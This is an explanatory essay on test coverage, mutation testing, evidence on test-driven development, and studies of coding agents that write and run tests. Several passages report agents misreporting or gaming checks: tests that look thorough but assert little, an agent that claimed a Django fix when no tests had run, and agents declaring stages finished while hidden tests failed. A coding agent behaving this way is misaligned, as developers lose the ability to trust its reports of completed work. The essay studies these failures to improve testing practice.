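A single test with a 60-euro order runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%, although no test covers an order with a shipping charge. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, measures how many of the possible outcomes of each decision the tests produce. The 60-euro order produces only one of the two outcomes of the `if`, so branch coverage is 50% until someone adds a test with an order small enough to be charged for shipping.

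Decisions often combine several conditions. Suppose members also get free shipping, and the line becomes `if total >= 50 or member:`. Orders of 60 and 10 euros from non-members still give full branch coverage, but no test would fail if somebody deleted `or member`. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) prevents this by requiring, for each condition, two tests that differ only in that condition and give the decision different outcomes. Here the missing test is a 10-euro order from a member, which differs from the other 10-euro order only in membership and ships free. With n conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. Ten conditions would therefore need at least 11 tests for MC/DC and 1,024 for every combination.

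The aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical airborne software, as Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) note in *Covered Is Not Checked*. Full MC/DC implies full branch coverage, which implies full statement coverage, but neither implication holds in reverse. These criteria all concern which code runs, and a test can run code without checking what the code produces.

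### Planting faults

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. A tool makes many mutants, runs the test suite on each, and counts a mutant as detected if at least one test fails:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original. The four mutants below are not equivalent. The team tests the original `shipping_fee` with orders of 60 and 10 euros, which give full branch coverage. The last column shows the shipping fee for a 50-euro order.

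| Version | 60 euros | 10 euros | 50 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 becomes 51 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| fee 0 becomes 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| fee 5 becomes 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The 60-euro test detects the changed 0 and the 10-euro test detects the changed 5. The two mutants that move the threshold pass both tests, so the mutation score is 2/4, or 50%. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros detects both and raises the score to 100%, while branch coverage stays at 100%. The mutant with `>` is the shop's old bug, which a customer had to report.

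No test can detect an equivalent mutant. If every price in the shop is a whole number of euros, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` doesn't change the program's behaviour, but the same edit is a fault if an order can come to 49.50 euros. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, as Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) point out in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, so somebody has to inspect the mutants that survive the tests, which requires reading at least some of the code.

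Real faults are often more complicated than a changed operator. Mutation testing therefore relies on the coupling hypothesis, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978. Under this hypothesis, tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect most of the complex ones.

A program can be wrong even when its test suite has a perfect mutation score. In the faulty leap-year function, changing the 4 in `year % 4 == 0` to 5, the 0 to 1 or the `==` to `!=` makes at least one of the three tests fail. The suite detects all three mutants, but the function still treats 1900 as a leap year. Mutation testing misses this fault because the tool can only alter existing code, and the fault is a missing rule.

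### Coverage, mutants and real faults

Suites with high coverage tend to detect more faults, but they also tend to contain more tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes tried to separate the effects of coverage and size. They built 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests for five Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines. For each program, they built 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They used the share of mutants that a suite detected as a proxy for its ability to find faults.

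In the study, coverage and mutant detection rose together when the number of tests was ignored. Their correlation, measured with Kendall's τ, was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and about 0 means that they are unrelated. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better than statement coverage at predicting mutant detection.

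Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps people find untested code but is a bad target. They also suggested that the aviation rule, which requires complete MC/DC, might add expense without improving quality. That suggestion seems too strong for their data, because their random suites rarely reached very high coverage of any kind, and some earlier researchers had found that coverage begins to matter only at very high levels.

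At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which is more favorable to coverage. They argued that programmers usually want to judge a single suite and seldom choose between many suites for one program. So they compared around 200 projects, each with its own tests, and found that statement coverage predicted mutant detection better than block, branch or path coverage. This comparison is more relevant to a team with one suite, although projects with high coverage may also have more careful programmers.

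Both studies used mutants in place of real faults. Andrews (2005) had earlier found that mutants made by a tool resemble real faults, while faults that people plant by hand seem harder to detect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested the substitution more thoroughly in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and isolated each fix from other edits made at the same time. They then built 480 pairs of test suites, where the two suites in each pair differed by exactly one test, which exposed the real fault.

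If mutants are a good substitute for real bugs, adding that test should also raise the mutation score. It did in 75% of the pairs, whereas statement coverage rose in only 46%. In 258 pairs, the extra test enabled the suite to find a real bug without running any new statements, so statement coverage did not change. The mutation score still rose in 59% of those pairs.

Overall, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues inspected the other 95 by hand. They thought that better tools could produce suitable mutants for 32 of them, such as a fault in which a programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. For the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the faults, they found no obvious small change that would produce a suitable mutant.

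When coverage stayed the same, a real fault was coupled to only two mutants on average. In a program with thousands of mutants, a test suite that finds a bug may have almost the same score as one that misses it. A team learns more from examining individual surviving mutants than from raising the score from 80% to 82%.

In 2018 Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection once they held suite size constant, though pushing the score to high levels still improved detection. But it isn't obvious that size should be held constant. When a programmer sees an untested branch in a coverage report and writes a test for it, the suite grows because of the report, so comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the report's effect. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) revisited the question of size, comparing tests chosen for coverage, tests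 chosen to detect mutants and tests chosen at random. They proposed estimating the probability that a suite meeting a given set of goals will detect a given fault, which fits the evidence better than treating coupling as all or nothing.

Premise 2 is also uncertain because Just and colleagues' 73% figure comes from faults that human developers had made by 2014. Agents may make similar mistakes, but the figure doesn't cover them.

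### Why a coverage target invites empty tests

Coverage is one of the measures that Robert C. Martin proposed in place of review. Here is the cheapest way to satisfy it for the shipping fee:

```
def test_shipping_fee_runs():
    shipping_fee(60)
    shipping_fee(10)
```

Branch coverage is 100%, and the test detects none of the four mutants. The test can fail only if the function crashes. Writing `assert shipping_fee(60) is not None` would make the test look more thorough, but it would still detect none of the mutants.

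Writing an assertion takes more work than calling the code, because the author has to know the correct result. A wrong assertion can also make the test fail, which a missing one never does. Someone who has to reach 90% coverage by a deadline therefore gains nothing from assertions and may lose time on them. The same is true of an agent told to raise coverage and keep the tests passing.

Schuler and Zeller proposed counting code as covered only if a check uses its results. *Silent Success* (2026) recounts their opening example, in which the tests ran 83% of the statements but checked none of their results.

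Rahman and colleagues measured the problem in 11 open-source Java projects, using the developers' own tests. For each branch outcome the tests covered, their tool forced the program to go the other way and reran the tests that reached that point. For 18% of the covered outcomes, the program took a different path and no test failed. A third of the methods with complete branch coverage had at least one such outcome. One of these methods turns a command-line option into text. The tests covered all eight of its outcomes, but the tool could reverse seven without any test failing, because the tests only checked that the text existed and began with the right words.

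These suites are somewhat less weak than the 18% would suggest. Rahman and colleagues examined a sample of 22 unnoticed changes and judged that eight had no effect on any result that mattered. To detect another eleven, the tests needed a different input, like the 50-euro order. Only two had a visible effect that an existing test could have checked but didn't.

In another experiment they switched off assertions but left the tests running exactly the same code, so coverage stayed the same. With all assertions off, the tests for Commons CLI, a library that reads command-line options, detected 49% of a separate set of planted faults, down from 91%. Most of the faults the tests still detected made the program crash.

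### Tests written by agents

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in established open-source programs. To pass a task, an agent had to write tests that succeeded on the working code, failed once the evaluators disabled the relevant code, and included every case an expert had marked as essential. It also had to list its new tests accurately. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex agent did best, passing 44% of the tasks.

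One task concerned the part of the document manager Paperless-ngx that processes incoming mail. To check the tests, the evaluators replaced the body of the function with `return 0`, so that it did nothing. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on messages that the program had already seen, asserting that it returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in the mailbox. These assertions are correct for such messages, but they also hold for a function that does nothing. The expert's tests used unread messages, which the function had to mark as read, delete or move, so they failed when it did nothing.

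Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern among the top models' failures. The tests looked comprehensive but had weak assertions. Agents usually tested what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or should leave unchanged. These models date from spring 2026, and each new version of Claude Opus had done better than the last on a subset of the tasks.

In October, *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task. Agents had to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line applications from its detailed specification, without seeing the application itself. Each application had 74 mutants on average, and each mutant broke a single requirement of the specification.

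| Model | Mutants detected | Tests that were correct | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the same models wrote the application from the specification. The stronger models could turn the specifications into programs that passed around nine in ten of the reference tests. Nearly all the tests these models wrote were correct, but they missed about half or more of the mutants.

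Most of the missed cases are ordinary. One application searches source code for patterns, and its specification says the search command accepts several files. A mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and detected this, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one, so it missed the fault. Another mutant produced a completion script for the wrong command shell. Claude requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, which was also true of the wrong script.

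When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the working application as well as the specification, more of its tests were correct, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The main obstacle was therefore that it wrote too few tests, about a fifth as many as the reference suites contained, rather than that it was uncertain about the right answers. At its highest reasoning setting, the same model reached 46.5%, at roughly five times the cost of the lowest setting. Claude, Gemini and Sol's pooled tests detected only 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude's alone.

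The 45% miss rate for Claude's tests does not measure how many of an agent's likely bugs they would miss, because Egashira and colleagues deliberately made narrow mutants. For 73% of the mutants, only one reference test failed. The reference suites detect every mutant because the researchers discarded any that the suites missed, so 100% is not a score that any human team has achieved. Neither this study nor *SWE Atlas* had people attempt the same tasks, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that people's suites have plenty of gaps too. However, the specifications were far better than most teams have. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

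Agents may also weaken tests by using mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a system. A test of the shop's checkout might replace the card company with a mock that accepts every payment, so the test runs quickly and charges nobody. But a mock only helps if it behaves like the part it replaces. If the test also replaces `shipping_fee` with a mock that always returns 5, it will pass even when the checkout sends the amount in cents. The wrong action can also satisfy an assertion about a mock. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to the web framework Django that passed because a different operation had made the call the test checked for.

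*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of edits) from 2025. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, against 13% for other contributors. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, against 26% of the others'. Part of this gap probably reflects which projects use agents. Within projects that used agents heavily, the difference was small (36% against 28%), and where agents were less active it was negligible. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code and did not measure whether the tests missed more bugs. Their evidence justifies mentioning mocks in an agent's instructions, but it does not show that mocks make agents' tests worse.

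### Giving the surviving mutants to an agent

Mutation testing has long required a lot of computing time. In Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, the charting library JFreeChart had nearly 30,000 mutants. If one run of its test suite took a minute, a single machine would need about three weeks to try them all. Google reduces the work by introducing faults only in lines that a programmer has just changed, and shows some of the mutants that the tests miss during code review. Data on almost 15 million mutants suggest that developers who are shown mutants write more tests and leave fewer mutants undetected.

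*An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes that detecting every mutant is neither practical nor desirable. Many undetected mutants aren't worth writing a test for. For example, a mutant that changes the wording of a log message is not equivalent to the original, so a test can detect it, but that test will mostly fail when somebody improves the wording.

Agents could do much of the remaining work. In *TestSuiteBench*, Claude Opus 5 created mutants to check its own tests in 33 of the 165 tasks without being told to. In 2025, Meta described a more deliberate version, in which a language model plants faults of a kind the company worries about, such as privacy breaches, and then writes tests that detect them. A surviving mutant is a much better target for an agent than a coverage figure, because a test without a useful assertion can raise coverage but won't detect the mutant.

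The agent still needs to know the right answer. Suppose the shop's program still contains the old `>` bug and the suite tests only orders of 60 and 10 euros. The tool changes `>` to `>=`, which makes the program correct, and this mutant survives. An agent that works from the specification will write `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0`, see it fail on the current code and find the bug. An agent that takes the expected value from the current code's output will write `assert shipping_fee(50) == 5`. This second test also detects the mutant and raises the score, but it will make the suite fail when someone fixes the bug.

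## Test-driven development among human programmers

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a small test and watches it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then refactors, which means tidying the code without changing what it does. The programmer then repeats the cycle with the next test. Because each test is written before the code it checks, the programmer cannot copy the expected value from that code's output.

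Beck, in *Canon TDD*, begins with a list of cases to test. For the web shop's vouchers, the list might contain a small order, an order just above 50 euros and a voucher worth more than the order. The developer turns only one of these into a test:

```
def test_voucher_on_small_order():
    assert total_to_pay(30, voucher=10) == 25
```

Thirty euros of goods, minus 10 for the voucher, plus 5 for shipping, comes to 25. The test fails because `total_to_pay` doesn't exist, so the developer writes it:

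```
def total_to_pay(goods, voucher):
    reduced = goods - voucher
    return reduced + shipping_fee(reduced)
```

The next test has 55 euros of goods and the same voucher, and the developer has to write the expected total after the `==`. The customer pays 50 euros if the voucher counts against free shipping and 45 if it doesn't. The colleague who reviewed the voucher change raised this question after the code was finished. It comes up earlier here, but only because the list included an order just above 50 euros. Suppose the shop decides on 45. The new test fails, the developer changes the last line to use `shipping_fee(goods)`, and both tests pass.

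Kent Beck, the American programmer who popularised TDD, came across the idea as a boy in the 1970s. According to TDD MOOC's *What is TDD*, one of his father's books advised programmers to type out the output tape they expected, then work on the program until the real tape matched. In the late 1990s test-first programming became part of Extreme Programming, a method based on short development cycles, and Beck published a book on TDD in 2002. Advocates claim that TDD leads to fewer defects, better design and higher productivity. One of these claims could be true without the others, since a method could reduce defects simply by making people work more slowly.

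### Four teams at Microsoft and IBM

The best-known evidence in favour of TDD is a 2008 study of three Microsoft teams and one IBM team by Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues. They compared each Microsoft team with another under the same higher-level manager that did not use TDD. As InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009) explains, none of the teams knew during development that anyone would study them. The researchers counted defects found before release, per thousand lines of code. Kelly, in *Study on benefits of TDD*, reproduces the results for each team:

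| Team using TDD | Defect density against the comparison team | Extra development time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM device drivers | 39% lower | 15–20% |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% lower | 25–35% |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% lower | 15% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% lower | 20–25% |

All four differences are large and go in the same direction. The teams' managers estimated the extra time. In *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (Chang, 2009), Nagappan points out that 35% of a 12-month project is another four months, but he expects a large saving in maintenance after release. The defect figures stop at release, so they do not confirm that saving.

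The Microsoft teams had chosen TDD themselves, and nobody monitored how closely they followed it. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers the study one of the stronger ones on the subject, but doubts that anyone can assume the same results when a manager imposes TDD. Teams that volunteer for a demanding practice may also be more careful in other ways. The Windows team consisted of two people, according to Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien (2007), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice*.

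Sanchez and colleagues followed the IBM team for five years, through ten releases of its drivers for the tills, scanners and receipt printers that shops use. The product grew from about 41,000 to 114,000 lines of code. Defect density stayed below industry averages, and all 11 developers who answered a survey said that writing tests had improved the product. But the team designed much of the system in advance and generally wrote its tests during coding, not before it. Its record is therefore good evidence for writing many tests alongside the code and running them every day, but much weaker evidence for writing tests first.

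### Experiments with students and professionals

In an experiment, researchers decide who uses TDD, so enthusiasts can't select themselves. Boby George and Laurie Williams had 24 professional programmers, working in pairs, write a program to score a bowling game. The TDD pairs took 16% longer, and their programs passed 18% more of the researchers' tests. However, the other pairs wrote hardly any worthwhile automated tests despite instructions to do so, which means the experiment compared testing with very little testing.

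Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They gave third-year students in Turin the bowling task, divided into small features, and told them all to write tests for every feature. One group wrote each test before the code it exercised, while the other finished a feature and then wrote its tests. Of the 35 students, 11 dropped out or never submitted a final version, leaving 11 in the test-first group and 13 in the test-last group. The researchers graded the programs with 105 tests that the students never saw.

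The test-first students wrote 52% more tests per hour on average, but the average quality of their programs was about the same, with the test-last group a negligible 2% higher. The test-first students also delivered 28% more features per hour, but this difference was not statistically significant in groups of this size. Erdogmus and colleagues still suggest that TDD raises productivity indirectly, because students who wrote more tests per hour delivered more features per hour in both groups. That argument is weak because both figures are divided by hours worked, so a fast student scores high on both even if the tests contribute nothing.

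Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, ran 12 experiments at four companies and eight universities, with 411 participants who had never used TDD. Each participant had two and a half hours for a small task, such as the bowling program or steering a vehicle around obstacles on a grid. The researchers compared TDD with iterative test-last development, which has the same short cycles, but programmers write the test after the code. They measured quality as the percentage of hidden tests that a program passed.

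TDD scored about 7 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval is from about 14 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference just misses statistical significance, but the interval excludes all but a very small average benefit to beginners. Results varied widely between experiments, from 27 points lower for TDD at one company to 17 points higher at another, which had only eight participants.

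### Small steps or tests first

If test-first and test-last programmers do about equally well when both work in short cycles, the short cycles may be what helps. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues examined this in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) with 39 professionals at two companies, who were learning unit testing and TDD in week-long workshops. Software recorded their programming, and the researchers divided each recording into cycles that ended whenever all of the participant's own tests passed. In 82 recordings, they measured the typical cycle length, how much cycle lengths varied, how many cycles began with a test, and how many consisted of refactoring.

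Programs were better when cycles were short and similar in length. In the statistical model for quality, shortening the typical cycle from the longest, almost 50 minutes, to the average of eight minutes corresponds to a gain of up to 14 percentage points. The share of cycles that began with a test mattered so little that the researchers' procedure dropped it from the models for both quality and productivity. More refactoring was associated with worse results. The researchers suspect that participants often added new, untested functions while refactoring, which the software could not distinguish from pure refactoring.

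The case for short cycles isn't strong either. The factors in the final model explain only about 12% of the variation in quality, and the causation may partly run the other way, because a programmer who is stuck on a bug takes longer to finish a cycle. Short cycles may also be a sign of skill, since an earlier study by Müller and Höfer found that cycle length and regularity best separated experts from novices. The finding about order has better support. In two controlled experiments where both groups worked in steps of similar size, Pančur and Ciglarič found no evidence that writing the test first improved quality or productivity.

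Fucci and colleagues also report a figure relevant to premise 1, although they collected it for another purpose. On features that participants had at least partly implemented, their programs satisfied on average only 66% of the researchers' hidden assertions. Some of those features were probably unfinished when time ran out, but the participants were professionals who had spent hours getting their own tests to pass.

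### Why the studies disagree

Santos and colleagues collected 36 earlier studies, whose estimates of TDD's effect on quality ranged from −39% to +267%. The choice of comparison probably accounts for much of this range. Twenty-nine studies compared TDD with waterfall development, in which testing waits until the whole program is written, and only five compared it with iterative test-last development. People who leave testing to the end may run out of time for it, as George and Williams's pairs show. TDD and waterfall therefore differ in the amount of testing, the size of the steps and the order of work all at once.

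Rafique and Misic's 2013 meta-analysis of 27 studies, *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, found that test-driven development (TDD) brought a small gain in quality and had little or no effect on productivity. In industry, the gain in quality and the loss of productivity were both much larger. Fucci and colleagues note in their summary that TDD did worse in academic studies that used an iterative test-last comparison.

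In Santos and colleagues' experiments, TDD lowered the performance of the 59 professionals more than that of the students, which is evidence against the idea that TDD works for professionals but not for students. The researchers suggest that professionals may be more attached to their old habits, or that their performance may have had further to fall because they did better with test-last development. Industrial studies tend to last months or years instead of hours, so developers have time to learn TDD and to benefit from their regression tests. A two-hour exercise ends before anyone changes the finished program.

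Some of the people in these studies were hardly doing TDD. Fucci and colleagues intended nearly three-quarters of their planned sessions to follow it, but in the median recording only a third of the cycles began with a test. Refactoring cycles don't need a new test, so even someone who followed TDD strictly would stay below 100%. But so few participants followed it strictly that the data can't show what strict adherence would achieve.

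Keeping only the best studies has not resolved the conflict. Turhan and colleagues found that TDD's advantage in quality shrank when they did this, while Munir and colleagues found an advantage only among the high-quality studies. The two groups reviewed different sets of papers and judged them differently.

The claim that TDD improves design has the least evidence behind it. Janzen and Saiedian, in *Does Test-Driven Development Really Improve Software Design Quality?*, remarked that more had been written about how to do TDD than about whether it worked. In one of their experiments, TDD seemed to improve how students divided up a program, but only ten students took part, split among three methods. Experienced programmers also disagree. Fowler's *Is TDD Dead?* records conversations that he and Beck had with David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, after Heinemeier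 Hansson declared TDD dead.

### When the tester is also the programmer

The evidence supports a more modest claim than the advocates make. Teams that write tests as they go, in small steps, probably end up with fewer defects than teams that leave testing until the end, and probably spend more time on the first version. Researchers have not shown that writing each test before its code helps, but they may have missed one benefit. Fucci and colleagues point out that their participants received fixed requirements at the start, whereas writing a test first might help people discover missing requirements, as it did with the 55-euro order. The other experiments with set tasks were also poorly suited to detecting this benefit.

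In all these studies, the same people wrote the tests and the code. Erdogmus and colleagues treat this as part of TDD, and their explanations for its possible benefits depend on it. A programmer who writes a test has to understand the task precisely, then concentrates on one small piece of it, and still remembers the code when a test fails a minute later. Refactoring also requires the programmer to reread the code in every cycle.

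Developers now also use TDD to direct coding agents, much as McCreary did while he still wrote the tests himself. The agent does the coding and often the refactoring, so the person can finish without knowing how the program works. The 39% to 91% reductions at Microsoft and IBM come from programmers who understood their code, so they can't be applied to people who don't.

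## Coding agents that work until the tests pass

One case remains on the list for the shop's vouchers, a voucher worth more than the order. This time the developer writes only the test and leaves the code to an agent:

```
def test_voucher_worth_more_than_order():
    assert total_to_pay(8, voucher=10) == 5
```

The voucher covers the 8 euros of goods, and the customer still pays 5 for shipping. The agent first runs the test on the existing code, which subtracts 10 from 8, adds the shipping fee and returns 3. The test fails with the message `assert 3 == 5`. The agent then finds the function and rewrites it so that the price of the goods can't fall below zero:

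```
def total_to_pay(goods, voucher):
    reduced = max(goods - voucher, 0)
    return reduced + shipping_fee(reduced)
```

The new test passes, but the older test with 55 euros of goods now fails, because the function returns 50 instead of the 45 the shop had decided on. The agent has gone back to calculating shipping from the reduced price. It reads the error message, changes the last line to use `shipping_fee(goods)` and runs the suite again. All the tests pass, so it stops and reports that the task is done.

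The developer's assertion served as the agent's instruction, feedback and stopping rule. It was a more exact instruction than "a voucher may be worth more than the order", which doesn't specify whether the unused 2 euros go towards shipping. After each edit, the agent could see from the failures what was still wrong, and it stopped when there were none. If the developer had typed 0 instead of 5, the agent would have given this customer free shipping, seen the test pass and stopped.

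The first run, before any edit, matters because a test that already passes gives no information about the edit. The test also has to fail for the right reason. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, distinguish a failure that exposes the reported fault from one where the test doesn't compile or the environment is broken. The last run also needs checking. Gao describes an agent that claimed to have fixed a fault in Django although neither of the two requested test suites had run any tests. The agent had used a name without importing it, in a function that the test runner also calls at startup.

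### Who writes the test

Much of the advice on coding agents recommends this cycle. In its 2025 guide to Claude Code, Anthropic suggested having the agent write tests from expected inputs and outputs, checking that they fail, and saving them before asking for code. The request for code should tell the agent not to change the tests. Beck keeps his list of test cases in a file, and when he types "go", the agent writes the next test and just enough code to pass it. Willison tells agents to use "red/green TDD", named after the colours many tools use for failing and passing tests.

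Under this advice, a person can write the tests, the agent can draft them for a person to approve, or the agent can write both the tests and the code, as McCreary's agent eventually did.

### Giving the agent the tests

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) measured how much supplied tests help on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The projects' developers added tests when they fixed these issues. Normally an agent sees only the issue and the old code, and evaluators run the hidden tests on its finished patch. Han and colleagues gave their agents the tests at the start.

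Their system splits the loop between several agents, none of which may change the tests. One reads the failing tests and their error messages, looks through the code and proposes a patch, but can't edit files. The system applies the patch and runs the tests. For each test that still fails, another agent steps through the program with a debugger and writes a report on the cause. The first agent then receives its earlier patches with these reports and proposes a new patch to the original code. If no patch passes every test after ten rounds, the system submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking an old test.

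With GPT-5 doing this work, TDFlow solved 94.3% of the issues when it had the developers' tests. When another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had to write tests from the issue, TDFlow solved 68.0% and cost four times as much per issue. Han and colleagues suspect some of the extra money was spent trying to satisfy tests that didn't capture the fault.

The tests that the agents received also decided whether they had succeeded, so the 94.3% doesn't measure how often their code was correct in general. Another result avoids this problem. On issues where all the model-written tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the old code and passed with the developers' fix, TDFlow solved 93.3% without seeing the hidden tests. A valid test therefore seems to help about equally whether a person or a model writes it, although issues that a model can test correctly are probably also easier to fix.

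Agents differ in how well they use the tests they get. Han and colleagues gave four other agent systems the same tests and the same model, GPT-4.1, on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of issues. These systems solved between 48% and 61% of the issues, while TDFlow solved 89%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers excluded runs that had failed for technical reasons, which removed nearly a third of the issues for one of the other systems.

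A model that works alone has difficulty writing a valid test before a fix exists. *TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024) measures this separately, using 449 of the same issues. The best model tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 23.6% of cases. That model is long out of date, but *REAgent* (2026) still reports averages of 23% to 46% for a system that improves its tests over several rounds, compared with 13% for one that only asks a model for them. Claude Opus 5's tests in *TestSuiteBench* were nearly all correct, but it had detailed specifications. An issue may describe only what went wrong, leaving the model to work out what should happen instead.

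Imperfect tests can still be useful. TDFlow solved most issues where only some of its own tests were valid, probably because it submits the patch that passes the most tests. Its success rate dropped sharply when none were valid.

### Drafts for a person to approve

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the second arrangement on 20 web applications. A model takes a short description, such as "a shopping website", lists the site's behaviours, and writes an acceptance test for each. Each test gives the steps a visitor would take and what should then appear on the page. A user can review these tests before any code exists. The coding agent then builds the site, and a second agent clicks through it in a browser and reports failures, such as a login form with no submit button.

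With capable models, this loop raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. A weaker model benefited only after the researchers replaced its unreliable feedback with a stronger tester's. The quality of the tester matters because a false report of failure may lead an agent to damage code that already works. The study doesn't show how much the user's review contributes, because it compares the whole loop with no loop.

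An earlier system called TiCoder relied more directly on people. It asked the user to confirm test cases before it wrote the code, and after five such exchanges its success rate was 46 percentage points higher. Liang, Gan and colleagues point out that some research on this kind of interaction simulates the user with a reference implementation. Such an implementation always gives an answer, even to questions that a real customer or developer would find ambiguous.

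### Asking the agent to test its own work

Advice to use TDD often becomes an instruction in the agent's prompt. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such instructions on the 500 SWE-bench issues. Without one, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the issues and wrote new test files for 84%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote new test files for only 2.4%.

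Chen and colleagues then told GPT-5.2 to write at least one test file. It did so on nearly every issue and solved 359, as many as before, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer with the same instruction. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 solved 13 and 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for Kimi extends to a loss of 6.4 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out that its tests helped. Without them, Kimi used about half as many input tokens.

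All the models could still run the projects' existing tests, so the experiment concerns only new test files. Those files also contained several times as many print statements as assertions. The agents apparently used many of them to see what the program did. A printed value can't make a test fail, so the agent has to detect a wrong value itself.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) reports a worse outcome. On 100 of the issues, a small model running on consumer hardware solved 31% whether or not it was told to write tests first. Its patches broke 9.94% of previously passing tests when it was told to, compared with 6.08% when it wasn't. When it was also given a text file listing which tests belong to which code, it broke only 1.82% and solved 29% of the issues. The paper concludes that small models benefit more from knowing which tests to check than from being told how to do test-driven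 development.

A few patches produce most of these differences. With the TDD instructions, four patches that broke every test in their sample account for 683 of the 799 broken tests, and the share of patches that broke anything rose only from 30% to 33%. The improvement from the text file also depends largely on two issues where the unassisted agent broke every test. Without those issues, the unassisted agent broke 160 tests, against 143 for the version with the file. The study is therefore decent evidence that the TDD instructions didn't help this model, but weak evidence that they harmed it.

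The same kind of instruction did help on short, self-contained programming problems. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), three models did better on the LiveCodeBench collection when they formulated tests before the solution than with any of four other prompting methods, such as planning the subtasks first. Working out examples may bring up cases that a model would otherwise skip, as the 55-euro order did for the shop's developer.

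It is hard to say how much of any gain comes from writing tests before code. Liang, Gan and colleagues note that a supplied test adds information about the task, so an improvement may come from the better specification. Researchers found little benefit from the order itself among human programmers.

### When the agent's own tests pass

An agent that writes its own tests also decides when it has finished. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these decisions with the results of hidden tests. They divided each of 73 features from the histories of real projects into two to ten stages, which an agent had to build in order on top of its own earlier code. For every stage, the agent received the required behaviour, the acceptance criteria, and the exact names and error messages to use, but it never learned whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. The ten agents included ones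 built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Knowing that the agent's tests had passed would therefore have raised an estimate of the chance that a stage was correct by only about two percentage points. In about 35% of all stages (0.738 × 0.473), the agent finished with its own tests passing but its code failed the hidden tests.

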